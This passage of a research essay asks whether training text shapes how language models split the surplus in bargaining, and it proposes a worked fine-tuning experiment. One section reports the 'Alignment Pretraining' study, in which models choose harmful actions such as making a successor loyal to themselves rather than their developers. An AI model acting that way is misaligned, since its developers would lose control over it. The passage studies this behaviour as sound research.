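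Bergemann and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, and the gains disappeared. Qwen3-8B's share of the surplus when buying from GPT-4.1 fell back to 20%. Part of the reward was based on the model's share of the surplus, but that part was zero whether the model walked away or accepted a loss, so the models learned to close deals. Later training can therefore erase a habit learned from text, at least when it rewards different behaviour in the same game.

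None of this shows that ordinary web text gave Qwen its original habits. Every training example was a negotiation in the same simulator, played by a model whose prompt included expert tactics, whereas records of bargaining on the web are scattered among text about everything else. The experiment shows that training on many concentrated examples of the right text can move the split, but the cultural argument is correct only if the sparse examples in web text had already moved it.

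### Changing a small part of the pre-training text

Only pre-training experiments can directly test the effect of that weak dose. Researchers would train two models from scratch on text that is almost identical except for how often shoppers succeed in bargaining, then give both models the same post-training.

Some of the models needed for such a test already exist. *Register Always Matters* describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with the same design, each trained on up to 100 billion tokens. One was trained only on adverts and commercial sites, and it did worse on standard tests than models trained on instructions or opinion. It would be easy to have these models bargain, but a difference between the advert-trained model and the others could come from its general competence rather than from what it learned about shopping. A better experiment would change perhaps 1% of the training text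 and keep the rest the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had extra machine-written documents, about 1% of their training data, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

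The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The table shows how often they chose the harmful action. The extra documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

| Pre-training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
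|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The version with text removed matters most for the bargaining question because it tests the effect of text that people had already put on the web. The filter caught about 9% of the pre-training text, so it may have removed other useful material. With only one model of each kind, some of the difference could also be chance variation between training runs.

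After identical post-training, the model with good examples still behaved better than the ordinary model. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. An experiment on bargaining would therefore have to test the models before and after post-training, because buyer-side text could have opposite effects on a base model and the assistant.

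Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a test that adds commercial text could start from an existing model. A test that removes text would be harder, because a model that has finished nine tenths of its training has already learned from that text.

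### Tracing a reply back to documents

Tracing methods start from a finished model and look for the documents behind a reply. An influence function estimates how a reply would change if the model had trained without a given document, which avoids retraining the model once per document. In its usual form, the score is

influence = *g*(reply)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

Here *g* is the direction in which each text would push the model's parameters, and *H* corrects for how sharply the model's errors change as the parameters move. Two texts that push in similar directions get a high score. Researchers have to approximate *H* for all but the smallest models.

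Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores identify the text a model learned from. They trained small models with and without sentences showing a particular grammar rule or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then measured how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of that kind. The figure was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". An ordinary keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly.

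The method would be harder to apply to bargaining because it requires a property that a filter can recognise and that particular examples teach, and a tendency to concede too early may come from thousands of unrelated documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers remove or reweight the data. Checking the scores by retraining also takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

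*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster tool that searches for exact wording. It finds the longest passages in a model's reply that also appear in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for OLMo 2, an open model, in under five seconds.

If a model playing the seller writes "I can let it go for 45 if you pick it up today", the tool might match the wording to old classified adverts in the training data. Such matches are good for forming hypotheses about where the phrasing came from. But the model might have asked for 45 even if it hadn't been trained on those adverts, and the tool's developers warn against treating matches as causes.

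### Separating the instructions from the conversation

Eom and Khandwekar translated the instructions and the conversation together, so either could have lowered the Korean prices. They suggest that future work have the same models bargain in English with Korean instructions and in Korean with English instructions. If prices stayed low whenever the instructions were in Korean, the translated wording would be the likely cause.

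They also propose pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse. If Korean made only the seller softer, games with a Korean-speaking seller and an English-speaking buyer should settle near the lower prices of the all-Korean games, and games with the opposite pairing should settle near the prices of the all-English games. If both sides contributed, prices for both mixed pairs should fall in between.

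Researchers would also have to check which language each model really uses. In the revised version of their paper, Sinha and colleagues report that 90–94% of turns in the buying-and-selling game were in the requested Indian language. GPT-4o also explained its offers in that language, while the other three models often explained theirs in English.

Even a fully crossed experiment could not separate *T* from *C*. If a model bargains differently in Korean, the cause could be what Korean text describes or how well the model handles Korean. Separating these two causes requires changing the training text.

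### A worked experiment

The following experiment combines fine-tuning with changes of role names and language, at a much lower cost than pre-training.

1. Start from an open base model, such as OLMo 3, whose training text is available for inspection.
2. Collect two sets of English stories about sales, matched for products, length, opening prices and number of offers. One set follows shoppers who end up paying less than the midpoint, and the other follows merchants who end up getting more. Neither mentions object X or ZUP, so the model cannot simply copy the game.
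3. Train one copy of the model on each set, and a third on the same amount of product description without any bargaining. Give all three the same short post-training so that they can follow instructions.
4. Have each copy play both sides of the game with limits of 40 and 60, letting the seller open in half of the games. Use "buyer" and "seller" in some games and neutral names in others, as psychologists have done with people. Run both versions in English and in Hindi, with the instructions in the language of the conversation.

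Three copies, two sets of names and two languages make 12 conditions. The number of completed deals that each condition needs is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the buyer's gain and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants set the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With *s* at 12, the top of the range in Sinha and colleagues' revised results, a difference of 2 points out of 20 needs about 565 deals per condition, or 6,780 in all. The same number would also show whether the effect of the stories differs by 2 points between English and Hindi, if the games with both kinds of names are pooled.

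This is probably a cautious estimate, because much of the spread in those results came from mixing strong and weak sellers. But if only half of the games ended in a deal, the experiment would need twice as many games. The researchers should then also count failed deals as zero and compare the copies again.

Two copies of a model trained on the same stories in a different order may bargain differently, and playing more games with each copy does not remove that variation. If the copies' averages varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, five training runs per set of stories would give about a 55% chance of detecting a 2-point difference within one condition. Ten runs per set and twice as many games would raise that chance above 80%.

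The next table gives a result that would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training text affects the split | Copies trained on shoppers' and merchants' stories split the surplus almost equally |
| Each language calls up its own script | The English stories change the split as much in Hindi as in English |
| Capability alone decides the split | The copies split the surplus differently, though they are equally skilled against a scripted opponent when both roles are averaged |
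| Post-training overrides earlier text | The copies still differ after identical post-training |
| Role names cause the asymmetry | The split is the same with neutral names |
| The order of moves causes the asymmetry | The split is the same whoever opens |

"Almost equally" needs a definition before the games begin. If all four combinations of names and language are pooled and results do not vary between training runs, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points. An observed difference below 1.3 points would then rule out a true difference of 2 points. A larger difference would support the claim that text can affect the split, but more than one row of the table could be true at once. For example, the stories might matter only when the prompt uses the word "buyer", which would support both the training-text and the role-name explanations.

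Bargaining stories would also be far more concentrated in the fine-tuning data than in ordinary web text. If they changed the split between buyer and seller, researchers could count how often shoppers and merchants win bargains in the base model's own corpus, then repeat the fine-tuning with stories in that proportion, mixed thinly into other text. If the effect persisted, it would be worth paying for a pre-training run without the original bargaining text. If the buyer's advantage were smaller in that run than in an otherwise identical run that included the text, this would be direct evidence that ordinary text had helped to cause it.
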